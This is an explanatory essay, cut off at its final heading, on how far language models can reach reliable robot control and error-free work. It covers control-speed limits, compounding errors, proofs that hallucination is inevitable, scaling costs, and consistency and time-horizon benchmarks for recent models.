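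Playground believes that some labs have begun training their models specifically to control robots, though it says its public results can't establish the cause. If it is right, general ability explains much of the slower progress but not the recent jump. That would fit the view that physical skill takes physical practice, since the models would have improved quickly once they got some. It would also mean that the practice can happen largely in simulators and produces results within months, which would count against the view that lacking a body will hold language models back for decades. Training on tasks that resemble the benchmarks could also raise the ratings without helping as much in a real kitchen.

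### Too slow to balance

Data and compute improve the model, but a robot also needs to react in time, feel what it touches, and have hands that fit the job.

Berman and colleagues estimate that a model would have to make about 83 decisions per second, or one every 12 milliseconds, to keep a legged robot upright by setting its joint forces directly. In mid-2026, language models answering without reasoning made 0.2 to 0.4 decisions per second, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. A robot whose weight sits a meter above its feet falls much like an upright pole, and a small lean grows more than a thousandfold in 2.5 seconds if nothing corrects it.

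Scaling in the usual sense widens the control-speed gap, because larger models and longer reasoning take more time. Faster chips and smaller models help, but closing the gap that way would take about eight doublings of speed. It is much easier to have a separate system handle the fast control. In Figure's *Helix*, a slow network interprets the scene and the instruction, and a small, fast one controls the robot's upper body 200 times a second. Similarly, a language model can write a program that controls the robot. The gap therefore rules out direct control by the language model, but not these other ways of connecting it to a robot.

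A robot arm bolted to a table can't fall over, so it can wait for the model. But it is still slow. *Introducing PhAIL* measures how many items per hour a person or a model can move:

| Who or what did the job | Items per hour |
|---|---|
| A person by hand | 1,331 |
| A person operating the robot remotely | 330 |
| π0.5, the best model | 64 |

The person was four times slower with the robot than by hand, and the model was five times slower than the person with the same robot. More training could close the second gap, and models newer than π0.5, which is from 2025, may have partly closed it. The first gap comes from the robot and its controls. A model might beat 330 items per hour because it doesn't need a remote-control interface, but it can't exceed the speed of the motors. Figure's humanoid was also slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels in the company's video, according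 to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

### Touch, hands and wear

Training can make up for a missing sense of touch surprisingly well. A roboticist who had set a series of challenges for robots told Scientific American that he had expected inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require force sensing. He then visited Physical Intelligence and learned that its robots do both using only cameras, after people had demonstrated each task hundreds of times. Playground's results also suggest that training can compensate for missing touch. On precision tasks, the index showed no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, but the leader's odds rose 21-fold over the next three months. The models were the main thing that changed, so at least some of the earlier failures that seemed to come from a lack of touch came from a lack of skill.

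Even so, robot makers are adding touch. Figure's *Scaling Helix* describes feeding force measurements to a network that handles packages. Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that the fingertips of the company's current robot can detect a force of three grams. When the camera's view is blocked, no amount of training data can replace touch sensing. No one seems to have published a scaling curve for touch data, and Index can't supply one because it is a collection of videos.

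Hands are more clearly an engineering problem. When Physical Intelligence tried the roboticist's challenges with its model π0.6, the robot could turn a sock right side out but not a shirt, because its gripper was too wide for the sleeves (eWeek, *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test*). A narrower gripper would have helped where a thousand times more data would not, and designing one takes much less time than training a new model. Designing a hand that suits every household job is harder.

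There is very little public information about wear. At 330 items an hour for eight hours a day, a robot hand would close almost a million times a year. A test with 420 trials can't show whether the hand's fingers, cables and sensors would survive that much use. Figure's previous humanoid handled more than 90,000 components at a BMW factory, according to Fox, but that count doesn't cover repairs. Better models might reduce wear by helping robots avoid collisions, but nobody has measured how often a robot breaks down at household work or what that costs.

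### Waiting for the robot to fail

Testing also slows progress, and it gets slower as robots improve. Developers learn a lot from failures. A robot that fails half the time produces 30 failures in 60 trials, which takes five hours if each trial lasts five minutes. If it fails once in a hundred trials, collecting 30 failures takes 3,000 trials and 250 hours, and somebody has to scatter the toys again for each trial. The robotics researcher Paxton (2026) quotes Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna as saying that "evaluation is the bottleneck" once models do fairly well. Paxton points out in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* that the problem is especially bad for robots that move around, because their benchmarks take so long to build and run.

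A lab can test a language model on thousands of questions at once by renting more processors. To run more robot trials at once, it needs more robots, rooms and people. Simulators avoid this need for tasks they model well, and may be one reason progress on those tasks has been so fast. Simulators are least accurate for soft objects and tight fits, where there is no good substitute for real trials.

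### The price of a finished task

Playground reports results for the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark that uses real robots. The best language model needs ten attempts on average to fully complete one of these tasks. Each attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $11 in model tokens. Including failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. That is about $230 per hour, excluding the cost of the robot, so a person is far cheaper for these tasks.

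Playground calculates that if the pace since September continued for a year, the best model would complete about nine in ten of these tasks. The cost and time per completed task would fall to about $12 and three minutes, simply because fewer attempts would fail. At the slower two-year pace, the model would complete about a quarter of the tasks. The forecasts use the same data but start the trend line at different points.

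The faster forecast requires about ten more doublings of the odds, after roughly three in the past three months. If the recent jump came from labs training their models on robots for the first time, some of it may be a one-time gain from the easiest improvements. But the slower forecast would then probably be too low, because most of the two years it is based on came before any such training began. A result well above 25% within a year seems likely, while 90% would take several more releases in a row as good as the last two.

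Neither forecast takes the hardware into account. Playground's calculation assumes that better models will fix the remaining failures as they fixed the earlier ones. If some of the hardest tasks need a better sense of touch or a different gripper, the success rate will level off until someone changes the robot. The number of such tasks is unknown, but a skilled person could find it by trying each task with the robot under remote control.

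## Why might probabilistic output rule out zero error?

People also expect language-model agents to be held back by their probabilistic output. They worry that a process involving chance must eventually go wrong, so it can never do work in which a single mistake is unacceptable. This simple version of the argument confuses randomness with error, but there are more careful versions, and some of them are mathematical proofs.

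### Random is not the same as wrong

Randomness does no harm when many outputs are right. For example, a model might prove the same theorem differently on each of five attempts. Removing the randomness doesn't remove mistakes, since a model at a temperature of 0 repeats the same ones.

In practice, even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. A forum post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, shows that (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 produces 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) produces 0.1. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines traced most of the variation to server load, in a paper quoted by Willison (2025) in *11th September 2025*. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because parallel processors finish at unpredictable moments. A server handles several users'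 requests together in a batch. The batch's size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the software adds numbers. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the text.

Morph's 2026 article of the same title reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. Making the calculations independent of batch size made all the outputs match, with an overhead of about 34%. Repeatable output makes faults easier to reproduce, but it hardly affects how often the model is wrong.

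Sampling rules out zero error in one strict sense. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that gives every string a positive probability has some chance of producing a false one. This observation matters little without an estimate of that chance.

### A small chance of error at every step

The best-known argument about size comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. He told a New York University seminar in September 2025 that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, basing each on the ones before it. A Japanese page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, quotes the thread in which he explained his reasoning.

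Let e be the probability that a step goes wrong. The first step is right with probability 1 − e. If the steps are independent, the first two are both right with probability (1 − e)², and all n are right with probability

P(success) = (1 − e)^n ≈ exp(−e·n)

If errors are independent, an agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right completes 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it needs a per-step error rate of 1 − 0.99^(1/1000), or about one error in 100,000 steps.

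| Error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

LeCun accepts that training can make e smaller, but argues that it can't eliminate the problem and that the solution is to stop generating text one token at a time. But the same formula applies to any system that has to make 1,000 separate decisions, whether or not it makes them in order. A clerk who gets one ledger entry in a thousand wrong, and never checks, also has a 37% chance of filling in 1,000 entries perfectly.

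### Do errors strike independently, and do they last?

Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* but questions three assumptions behind it: that e is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that no error can be repaired. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

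Independence matters because, at the same error rate, clustered errors cause fewer tasks to fail. Suppose an agent attempts twenty tasks of 1,000 steps each. It gets nineteen right but misunderstands the last one and makes 20 mistakes in it. Its error rate is one in 1,000 steps, for which the formula gives a 37% success rate, but it succeeded at 95% of the tasks. Clustering makes long tasks more feasible but not safe, since one task in twenty still failed.

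Repair makes a bigger difference. Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which the agent can go off track and get back on. If it goes off track with probability e at each step and, once off, gets back with probability r, then over a long task it is on track r/(r + e) of the time. With e at 0.1% and r at 10%, that share is 99%. If only the final result counts, the success rate would level off at 99% as tasks get longer, instead of falling toward zero.

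Agents repair many of their mistakes. In the robot tests that Du and colleagues examined, GPT-6 Astra repaired more than half of its failed actions. Software that checks the work makes repair easier. A writer who left an average of one uncorrected mistake per million lines would have about one chance in 24 million of completing the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof without one. Lean identifies every faulty line, so mistakes take time to fix but don't remain in the finished proof.

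Some errors do last, because the agent doesn't notice them or can't undo them. For example, it can't take back a payment to the wrong account once the recipient has spent the money. LeCun's formula still applies to these errors, but with a smaller e. If an agent makes one error in 1,000 steps and repairs 95% of its errors, its success rate over 1,000 steps is about 95%. To raise that success rate to 99%, it must repair 99% of its errors. So the argument doesn't rule out long tasks if the agent can repair enough of its errors.

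### Must every model be wrong somewhere?

A stronger claim is that no model can avoid errors, whatever its size or training. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove a version of this in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They define a hallucination as any disagreement between a model's answer and the correct one, which is broader than the usual meaning of a plausible falsehood. They treat a model as a program that always produces an answer, and "truth" as any rule a computer could follow to assign one correct answer to each question.

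Their proof lists all the models and all the questions, then chooses the truth so that each model gets at least one question wrong:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Correct answer, by construction | no | no | yes |

The correct answer to question 1 is the opposite of model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 is the opposite of model 2's answer, and so on. A second construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions. It allows more than two possible answers and sets the correct answer to question n to one that none of the first n models gave.

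The proof is sound, but it defines the correct answers so that the models get them wrong. It doesn't show that a model must get any particular question someone might ask wrong, such as the capital of Australia. It also doesn't depend on probabilities, since its models are deterministic. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the argument to probabilistic models by excluding each model's most probable answer from the correct ones.

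Being wrong on infinitely many questions can also be harmless. A model that failed only on questions more than a billion characters long would satisfy the theorem, and nobody would notice. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that with enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long questions tend to be, the probability of a hallucination can be made as close to zero as desired, even though the model still gets infinitely many questions wrong. This too is a result about what is possible in principle, and enough good data may not exist for many rare facts.

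Xu and colleagues also set limits on their result. A model can avoid hallucinating by never answering. They call their general theorem "inapplicable" to models that get information from databases or other tools, because the theorem assumes that a model learns about the truth only from training examples.

### Undecidable questions and limited memory

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, repeat this argument and add others. (Their printed proof of the infinite version has a slip. It picks the model to contradict by taking k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so it catches each model only once. Xu and colleagues' proof avoids the problem.)

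A further argument uses a natural question, whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program. Suppose a model were wrong on only finitely many programs. Someone could then put the right answers for those programs in a table, use the model for the rest, and have the algorithm that Turing proved impossible. The model must therefore be wrong on infinitely many programs.

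Turing's proof rules out a model that answers yes or no every time and is always right. A model that may also answer "I don't know" can be right whenever it answers yes or no. It could answer yes after observing a program stop, no when it has a proof that the program runs forever, and "I don't know" otherwise.

Mohsin and colleagues also show that a model of limited size can't store an unlimited number of unrelated facts. For example, recording a trillion coin flips takes a trillion bits, whatever the network's design. This limits the model's memory, but an agent can look facts up in a database, which can grow without retraining the model.

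These theorems guarantee only that each model fails on some questions, so a model can still do the job someone gives it without ever making a mistake. In *The Scaling Trap*, Power compares the hope of eliminating hallucinations to building a perpetual motion machine. That comparison is misleading because the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion in every machine.

### Why models guess, and when they could abstain

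*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to predicting an error rate. Its results concern base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training, and they link writing true statements to the simpler task of recognizing them.

Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true and half are randomly chosen falsehoods. Any language model can take it, by marking a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that mostly writes true statements must give them higher probabilities than false ones, so it should do well on the quiz. Conversely, if nothing in the training data separates true statements from false ones, the model will do badly on the quiz and will also write falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

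error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the quiz) − (true statements ÷ false statements) − δ

The second term is small when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where 364 of 365 dates are wrong. The third, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from actual frequencies at the threshold. Ordinary training to predict text keeps δ small, because when δ is large, just rescaling the model's probabilities could reduce its loss.

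For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they derive a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts seen exactly once is a good estimate of how often a new question will concern a fact not seen at all. This holds for any method of fitting the distribution of text, so replacing next-word prediction with another such method wouldn't help.

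But the bound applies only to models that faithfully reproduce the distribution of text. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". Their counterexample is a program that has a calculator and a list of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it would predict text very poorly.

They think later training leaves so many hallucinations partly because the usual tests reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A guess can then only raise the score. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

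p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. A job that tolerates one error in 100,000 answers would call for a penalty of 99,999.

Abstention is a good reply to the impossibility theorems, but it has two practical limits. First, the model has to recognize when it is likely to be wrong, because a confidence threshold can't catch errors the model makes confidently. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) finds that larger models tend to be better calibrated, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy more closely, though reinforcement learning can make calibration worse. Second, someone has to handle the cases the model leaves unanswered. An accounting agent can leave a doubtful invoice for a colleague, but a robot carrying a pan of boiling water can't stop deciding what to do.

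### How much of the answer is in the question

Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proposes a limit that depends on the task. Its reliability ceiling is

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone sees the request, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the request removes. Suppose a customer wants one of eight equally likely flights, and the request rules out six. The request removes two of the three bits of uncertainty, so R* is 2/3. No model, however large, can reliably pick the flight the customer wants from the two that remain.

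An agent can fix this by asking. Majumdar distinguishes missing information that someone could supply, as in this example, from matters of taste that have no settled answer, as in poetry. For arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified code, the ceiling is already 1, so these limits don't rule out perfect reliability in several kinds of work where people most want it.

A second part of the theory concerns errors that spread as the model writes. Majumdar expects them to do less damage in code, where most dependencies are local, than in poetry, where an early mistake can affect everything after it. Checking each step also helps more with code. One proposition states that the chance of failure approaches 100% as the output gets longer. As printed, it assumes that the error per step is at most ε, a condition that a perfect model also meets. The conclusion requires an error of at least ε at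 every step, and LeCun's critics dispute that assumption.

### The price of accuracy

Errors might be avoidable in principle but too expensive to avoid. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, call it "intractable by any reasonable measure" to make language models reliable enough for science. They start from the 2020 scaling laws and treat a model's loss as its error. If error is proportional to C^(−α), where C is compute, then cutting it by a factor of k takes k^(1/α) times the compute:

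| Exponent α | To halve the error | To cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (averaging random samples) | 4 times the compute | 100 times |
| 0.1 (a generous value for language models) | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.05 (the 2020 value for compute) | about a million times | 10^20 times |

The last row agrees with Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, which says that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Better algorithms don't change the exponent, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*. They reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three per year. At that pace, better algorithms alone would take 21 years to reduce it by a factor of ten billion.

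The calculation is correct, but the loss is a poor measure of error because part of it is a floor that reflects how unpredictable text is. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, reply that allowing for a floor doesn't help, because the total loss then falls even more slowly at large scale. They are right about the total, but the part above the floor is what matters here. On the curve that Microsoft fitted for MAI-Base-2, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by 21% and the part above the floor by 56%. Cutting that part tenfold would take about 450,000 times the compute, which is still a huge increase but about 20,000 times smaller than a ten-billionfold one.

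Succi and colleagues also give a reason to expect small exponents. They adopt a theory from earlier work in which α is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent dimensions along which the data vary. If d is around 100, α would be 0.04. That would explain why text prediction improves so slowly, but not how fast errors on a particular task disappear.

### Does the law cover reinforcement learning and tools?

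The 2020 laws describe models trained only to predict text. GPT-4.5, Coveney and Succi's main example of diminishing returns, was such a model, and they contrast it with reasoning models like o3. Reinforcement learning trains a model to succeed at tasks, and tools can remove whole classes of error without more training, as code execution does for multiplication.

Recent progress doesn't fit an exponent of 0.1. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the best model's failure rate fell from about 95% in July 2025 to 2.4% in September 2026, a fortyfold cut. With an exponent of 0.1, this would have taken about 10^16 times the compute, far more than the actual increase. The gains must have come largely from something the formula leaves out.

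This doesn't show that the last errors will be easy to remove. Getting from 95% failure to 2% may be much easier than getting from 2% to one in a million. Reinforcement learning also needs failures to learn from, and these become rarer as the model improves, as they do in robot testing. If each tenfold improvement takes the same number of failures, it needs ten times as many attempts as the one before. The scaling exponent would then be 1, much better than 0.1, but nobody has shown that training works this well at such low error rates. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) treats a scaling wall as specific to one task, one resource and one range of budgets, so a curve for text prediction is weak evidence about how much training it would take to produce reliable invoices.

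### A bare model and the system around it

A bare model therefore has some proven limits. If it samples from all possible outputs, it has some chance of producing a wrong one. If it must answer every question, it will get some wrong, and if it is a well-calibrated base model, it will invent a predictable share of obscure facts. Only the last limit is quantified, and the figure may not hold after further training.

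A model and its harness together are still a computer program, so adding a harness doesn't automatically exempt the system from the theorems. If it must answer every yes-or-no question about whether programs stop, it will also be wrong infinitely often. Engineers can change the task by restricting the questions, supplying missing information, letting the system decline, and rejecting any output that fails a check.

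For some jobs, this is enough to guarantee the result. Mohsenvand's arithmetic system, for example, limits its neural network to so few cases that he could test them all. If a model proposes a proof and Lean accepts it, the remaining risk is a fault in the checker or a theorem statement that doesn't match what people meant.

Most jobs don't have a finite list of cases or a perfect checker. An agent that answers customers' letters has neither, and no theorem determines how often it will be wrong. Its error rate might be one in a hundred or one in a million, and we can only find out by measuring it.

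## How reliable are current models?

In late 2026, the strongest models were nearly consistent on short, elementary questions, and they repeated most of their remaining mistakes every time. They were much less reliable on long tasks. Studies disagree about whether consistency is rising as fast as ability. They define consistency differently, and the most detailed comparison includes no models after mid-2026.

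### Sixteen right answers in a row

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues released in November 2026, is Google DeepMind's test of reliability on easy questions. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variations that change details such as names, the order of clauses or the colors in a picture, but not the difficulty. Every model answered every question six times, without tools.

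The strictest score, family pass^4, is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each. Six of the 18 models show the range:

| Model | One attempt (pass@1) | Same question four times (pass^4) | Whole family, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
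| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The family scores have margins of error of about 4 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 7 for Claude Fable 5.2. Refusals and answers cut off by a length limit count as failures. Without them, Claude Fable 5.2 would score 76.9%.

One wrong answer among the 24 that a model gives to a family cuts the family's score from 100% to 33%. The model has then answered one question correctly five times out of six, and only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of those six answers contain no mistake, so pass^4 for that question is 1/3.

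Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra did better than its single-attempt accuracy would suggest. If each answer had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, it would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time. Its errors are concentrated in a few questions. Judging by the scores, it got about 11 of the 544 questions wrong every time, and these account for roughly nine in ten of its errors. Asking again doesn't help with such questions. Some of the 11 may be faulty, since an audit found that about 3% of all the models' wrong answers were possibly correct or defensible.

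Randomness is a bigger problem for weaker models. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family scores came from questions a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models rarely lack the ability these questions require, because they succeed at least once in practically every family. That standard is lenient, since a model can meet it while always failing one of a family's four variations. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variation. All 18 together got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 of 324 on the other three variations. Chance probably doesn't explain why models from different companies failed on the same variation, so something about its picture or wording must be hard for them.

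### Mostly a problem of seeing

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers by cause, and it classified 73% as errors of visual perception. The models misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture, or they miscounted objects, often ones that overlapped, such as keys bunched on a ring. In 40% of the cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, assigned the same cause 84% of the time.

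Extra reasoning helps least with these errors. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut its family score on mathematical and symbolic questions from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on vision questions only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Writing out steps helps a model keep track of letters or numbers, but if it has miscounted the keys, it may reason correctly from the wrong count. GPT-6 Astra showed a similar weakness in the robot tests, where it usually found the right object but misjudged its exact position.

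The weakness is shrinking quickly in the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 73.9% on the vision families, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 90.2%.

### How people did

The researchers selected questions that models had failed, so the failure rates don't show how often models get everyday questions wrong. At least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had to get each original question wrong at least once in four attempts. The variations had to pass a similar test. Sixteen of the 18 models in the final comparison came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the researchers couldn't write questions around those models' mistakes. But they later used answers from models in the comparison when they checked the questions for flaws and dropped one variation from each family. The questions also target weaknesses of older,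 related models.

Four people also answered each original question, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. The researchers then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people solved, which raised people's accuracy from 80.3% to 90.8%. People typically took about a minute per question in the final set. Although the selection favored people, 12 of the 18 models scored above 90.8% on single attempts over the whole set.

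Nobody gave people the variations or asked them the same question several times, so there is no human figure to compare with GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%. A fair comparison would also be difficult, because people remember their earlier answers.

People did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on pictures, while models did the reverse. When one question asked about an event that had never happened, three of the four people answered with the name of a real treaty. Models' mistakes look absurd partly because they fall on questions that people rarely get wrong, so how absurd they look is a poor guide to how many mistakes models make overall.

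### Does consistency improve with ability?

Answering a question about a picture takes one step, whereas an agent's work can take hundreds. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents on multi-step tasks. They took their approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers treat reliability as several properties:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same.
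- Robustness is whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or someone rephrases the instructions.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results.

They measured these properties with twelve metrics on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. They ran each task five times on each of 15 models, which date from early 2024 to mid-2026. The newest models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

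Over those 24 months, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their confidence matched their average success rate more closely. On GAIA, however, they were no better at identifying which of their own attempts had failed. Most models handled failing tools well, but many still did worse when someone reworded the instructions.

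Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

Their definition of consistency may also explain part of this result. For each task, they calculate outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed:

| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
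|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

An agent that fails a task on every run gets a perfect consistency score of 1, so a small model can score well by always failing. A better model that solves the task in three of five runs scores only 0.04, although most users would prefer it. The overall consistency score also depends on whether runs follow similar steps and use similar resources, so it penalizes an agent that reaches the right answer by two different routes.

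Rabanser and colleagues chose these measures to separate reliability from accuracy. An auditor, for example, may want an agent to follow the same steps every time. But pass^k is a better guide for someone who needs every run to succeed, because an agent that always fails scores 0 on it. The finding that larger models are often less consistent doesn't show that they are worse at work that requires every run to succeed.

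### What has changed since mid-2026

The newest models do seem to be more consistent, at least on short questions. *Humanity's First Exam* includes several models along with earlier versions of them, which makes it possible to compare how fast two kinds of failure fell. Four pairs have closely matching names:

| Earlier and later model | Fails a single attempt | Fails at least once in 16 attempts |
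|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | 3.2%, then 2.2% | 16.6%, then 7.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.9%, then 2.7% | 20.9%, then 13.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5.2 | 14.3%, then 6.6% | 50.3%, then 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.2%, then 12.9% | 55.3%, then 43.2% |

GPT-6.2 Astra cut failures on single attempts by about a third and failures over 16 attempts by more than half. In the other pairs, both kinds of failure fell by about a third for Sol, half for Fable and a fifth for Flash. Reliability improved roughly as fast as accuracy, or faster, in all four pairs. GPT-6.2 Astra would score above 0.99 on these questions even by Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency.

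These questions involve no tools or long sequences of actions, so agents may still be less consistent. On the test of 507 business tasks, GPT-6 Astra was fairly consistent, but Kimi-K3 was not. High ability without consistency is still common, though not every leading model has this problem any longer.

### How long a task an agent can complete

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. The best-known measure of this is the 50% time horizon from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. It is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. The agent itself may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

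Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR calculates it. METR had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, with an automatic check for each. It timed engineers on them, usually with about four attempts per task, and averaged the times of the successful attempts. It then ran each AI model on the tasks several times and fitted a curve to the results:

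log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

GPT-4's 50% horizon was about 4 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025, and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at 63 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for the same model, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

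METR's November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

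Reliability has grown almost as fast on this measure. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled nearly eight times, and the 80% horizon, which was 37 seconds for GPT-4, doubled nearly seven times. This result is more encouraging than Rabanser and colleagues' because the measure depends only on whether the agent succeeds, not on whether it takes the same steps each time. An 80% success rate is still far too low for much unsupervised work.

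### How far to trust the horizons

The growth rate is better established than any single horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had few very long tasks and that human times for those were often guesses. Claude Opus 4.6 also solved so many tasks that METR had little evidence of where its success rate would fall to 50%. The interval for its horizon therefore spans a factor of twelve.

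Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people affects the time horizons of all models. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR also ignored people's failed attempts. Counting these increases the estimated task times and raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual engineers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

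The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimated, every model's horizon doubles, but the growth rate stays the same. An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change it. For example, METR may have had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

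Changing the tasks had a modest effect on the estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January and re-estimated 14 of 33 models, the new figures were generally within the old confidence intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they question whether equal growth in human time means equal progress. They let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI depends on its length, instead of assuming METR's straight line. Their curve was better than METR's line at predicting results that hadn't been used in the fitting. It is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were barely harder for AI models than two-minute ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the curve is close to straight,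 so the flat stretch doesn't undermine the more recent growth.

### From a coin flip to 99%

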